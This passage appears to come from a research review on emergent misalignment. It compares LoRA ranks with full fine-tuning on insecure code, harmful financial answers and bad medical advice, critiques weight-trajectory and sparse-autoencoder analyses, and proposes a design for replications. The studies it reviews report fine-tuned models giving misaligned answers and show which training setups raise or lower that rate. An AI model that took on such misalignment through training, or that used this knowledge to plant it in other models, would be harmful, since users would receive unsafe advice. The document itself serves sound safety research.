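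Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after low-rank LoRA and 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning. The two methods also moved the activations in opposite directions along an axis that separates misaligned from aligned answers. The cosine between the change in activations and that axis was +0.17 with a rank-one adapter and −0.10 with full fine-tuning, and no LoRA rank they tried produced a negative cosine.

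Full fine-tuning therefore can't be treated as LoRA with a very high rank, at least in this case. But the learning rates also differed, and some of the results come from one seed. Full fine-tuning also isn't always safer, since fully fine-tuning the model on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers more than 20% of the time.

Increasing the rank may not always change misalignment in the same direction. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, trained the coding version of the same model at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. Loss on insecure code fell steadily as rank increased, but average misalignment peaked near rank 50. The misalignment rates were only around 2%, and two questions produced most of the effect. The runs above rank 192 used 4-bit weights to save memory, which may have contributed to the decline in misalignment.

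### Changes in the weights and changes in behaviour

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined whether emergent misalignment can be reversed and whether the adapter's weights show when the misalignment begins. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a harmful and a sound answer. They trained in three phases, using either harmful, then sound, then harmful answers, or sound, then harmful, then sound answers. One setup used a single rank-one adapter with α = 256, and the other used rank-32 adapters with α = 64 on all the target modules.

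The models' rapid realignment largely disappeared when the sound and harmful answers were similar in length. In the original data, the sound answers were much longer. About 40 sound examples were enough to sharply reduce misaligned answers, and the rank-one model stayed aligned even after more harmful training. With similar lengths, a realigned model could become misaligned again. An adapter trained on the original data may have learned about answer length as well as safety, so a removal test on it could have located the wrong behaviour.

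For the weights, Rao and colleagues measured how sharply the adapter's path turned during training. If v(t) is a column of B or a row of A at step t, they computed

cos[v(t − 5) − v(t), v(t + 5) − v(t)]

The result is −1 when the weights move in a straight line and +1 when they reverse completely. Earlier work had linked a sharp turn to the onset of misalignment. Rao's group found such a turn near step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with a change in behaviour. Later phases had many turns, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

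This is evidence against using turns as a general sign of misalignment, but the comparison is loose because the turn at step 200 occurred in the rank-one setup, while the misalignment scores cited with it came from the rank-32 setup. At rank 32, A and B can also change without changing their product, so a turn in the factors doesn't necessarily mean a turn in ΔW.

The experiment looked for a signature in the weights but did not test the effect of perturbing them. The adapter still caused the misalignment, because the base weights were frozen. To test whether the turn itself caused it, one could take the adapter from just before step 200, add the weight change from the turn, and measure misalignment. An equally large change from a straight part of the path would serve as a control.

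### Adapter features at different ranks

Prasanth K compared adapters for Gemma-2-9B at ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32, all trained on the same 10,000 instruction examples with the same seed. At six layers, Prasanth K trained sparse autoencoders on the difference between the adapted and base activations, then compared their features with those in Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders trained on the base model.

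Adapter features had an average cosine similarity of about 0.071 with their closest Gemma Scope matches. The average angle between the main 256-dimensional subspaces of the two feature sets was about 74 degrees. Neither result changed much with rank, although the number of active features per token at layer 38 rose from 30 at rank 4 to 42 at rank 32. Prasanth K concludes that LoRA features are largely separate from the base model's features at every rank.

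These figures are close to what chance would produce. Each figure is the best match among 16,384 features, and in 3,584 dimensions the best of that many random directions would have a cosine of about 0.067. Prasanth K instead compares 0.071 with an expected value of about zero, which is right only for a single random pair of directions. Two random 256-dimensional subspaces would have an average angle of about 77 degrees.

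The adapter-specific autoencoders reconstructed the activation differences 46% to 86% better than Gemma Scope. However, Gemma Scope was trained on whole activations, so it might reconstruct differences poorly regardless of what the adapter had learned. A fairer test would encode the adapted and base activations separately and then compare the active features.

The study measured how far the features of adapters of different ranks were from the base model's features, but it never compared the adapters' features with one another. Even if these distances are reliable, they don't show that the adapters learned the same things. The adapted models also gave the same outputs as the base model on the test prompts, so there was no change in behaviour for the features to explain.

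### What a replication should vary

A replication needs new adapters, not just more prompts.

| What to vary | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Seed | Input directions can change almost completely |
| Rank, with at least one full fine-tune | The rank limit can change both the weights and the behaviour |
| Learning rate, chosen separately for each method | A poor rate can look like an effect of rank or method |
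| Target matrices | An adapter on attention alone can't show what MLP updates would do |
| Data, including the length and format of answers | The adapter may learn a superficial difference |
| Base model | The same recipe can produce very different weight changes |

It is best to change these one at a time. An experimenter who changes the rank should also report whether α/r stayed constant, because changing α/r also changes the adapter's scale.

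The original adapter shouldn't count as one of the replications, since the experimenter may have noticed the finding only because it was unusually strong there. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) gives an example from a competition entry. With one seed, more training data appeared to reduce the error rate from 4.9% to 3.5%. The 95% interval for one step of this improvement excluded zero, but it accounted only for variation between test items, not between training runs. With three new seeds, the average error stayed between 3.97% and 4.07% at all four data sizes.

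Harmless control adapters need the same care. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs 12 of its 13 harmful datasets with sound answers to the same prompts and trains both adapters with the same settings and seed, which is a good way to isolate the effect of the answers. But it trains each model only once, and answers to the same prompt may still differ in length.

Before training the new adapters, the experimenter should write down a claim that can be tested in all of them, such as "removing the updates in layers 12 to 17 lowers the score more than removing any other six-layer block". Layers and matrices correspond across adapters for the same base model, but the third rank-one term in one adapter need not correspond to the third in another. To test whether an output direction from the first adapter also matters in the second, one can project it out of the second adapter's update and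 compare the effect with that of removing other directions that carry a similar amount of the update's output.

The tests take little compute compared with training. For a 26-layer model with adapters trained with five seeds at each of three ranks, removing one layer at a time takes 390 measurements, or six and a half hours at one minute each.

### When a small adapter is a useful model

A deliberately small adapter, such as the rank-one reasoning adapter described earlier, can show how small a weight change is enough to produce a behaviour. It can also suggest what to test in larger adapters and fully fine-tuned models. If removing the small adapter's updates in a few layers eliminates the behaviour, one can restore the base weights of those layers in a fully fine-tuned model and check whether the behaviour disappears there too. If it does, and reverting other layers with changes of similar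 size has less effect, the small adapter was a good guide to which layers the behaviour depends on.

Some findings carry over between models. Drake and Eberstadt took a misalignment direction from one model's activations and added it to a second model that shared only its pretraining with the first. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In another experiment, removing a model's own direction reduced misalignment from 21% to 10%.

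But steering a model away from the same kind of direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice had the opposite effect, raising misalignment from about 24% to 50%. The increase occurred with all three training seeds, while random directions caused no increase. A direction that controls a behaviour in a finished model may therefore be unreliable for preventing that behaviour during training.

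Small adapters are least useful as models of larger changes when their limited rank helps produce the effect, as it seems to for intruder dimensions and for misalignment from insecure code in Qwen2.5-32B. Testing several ranks can help detect this, but the reversal that Drake and Eberstadt observed appeared only with full fine-tuning. Studies that draw conclusions about full fine-tuning should therefore include at least one fully fine-tuned model.
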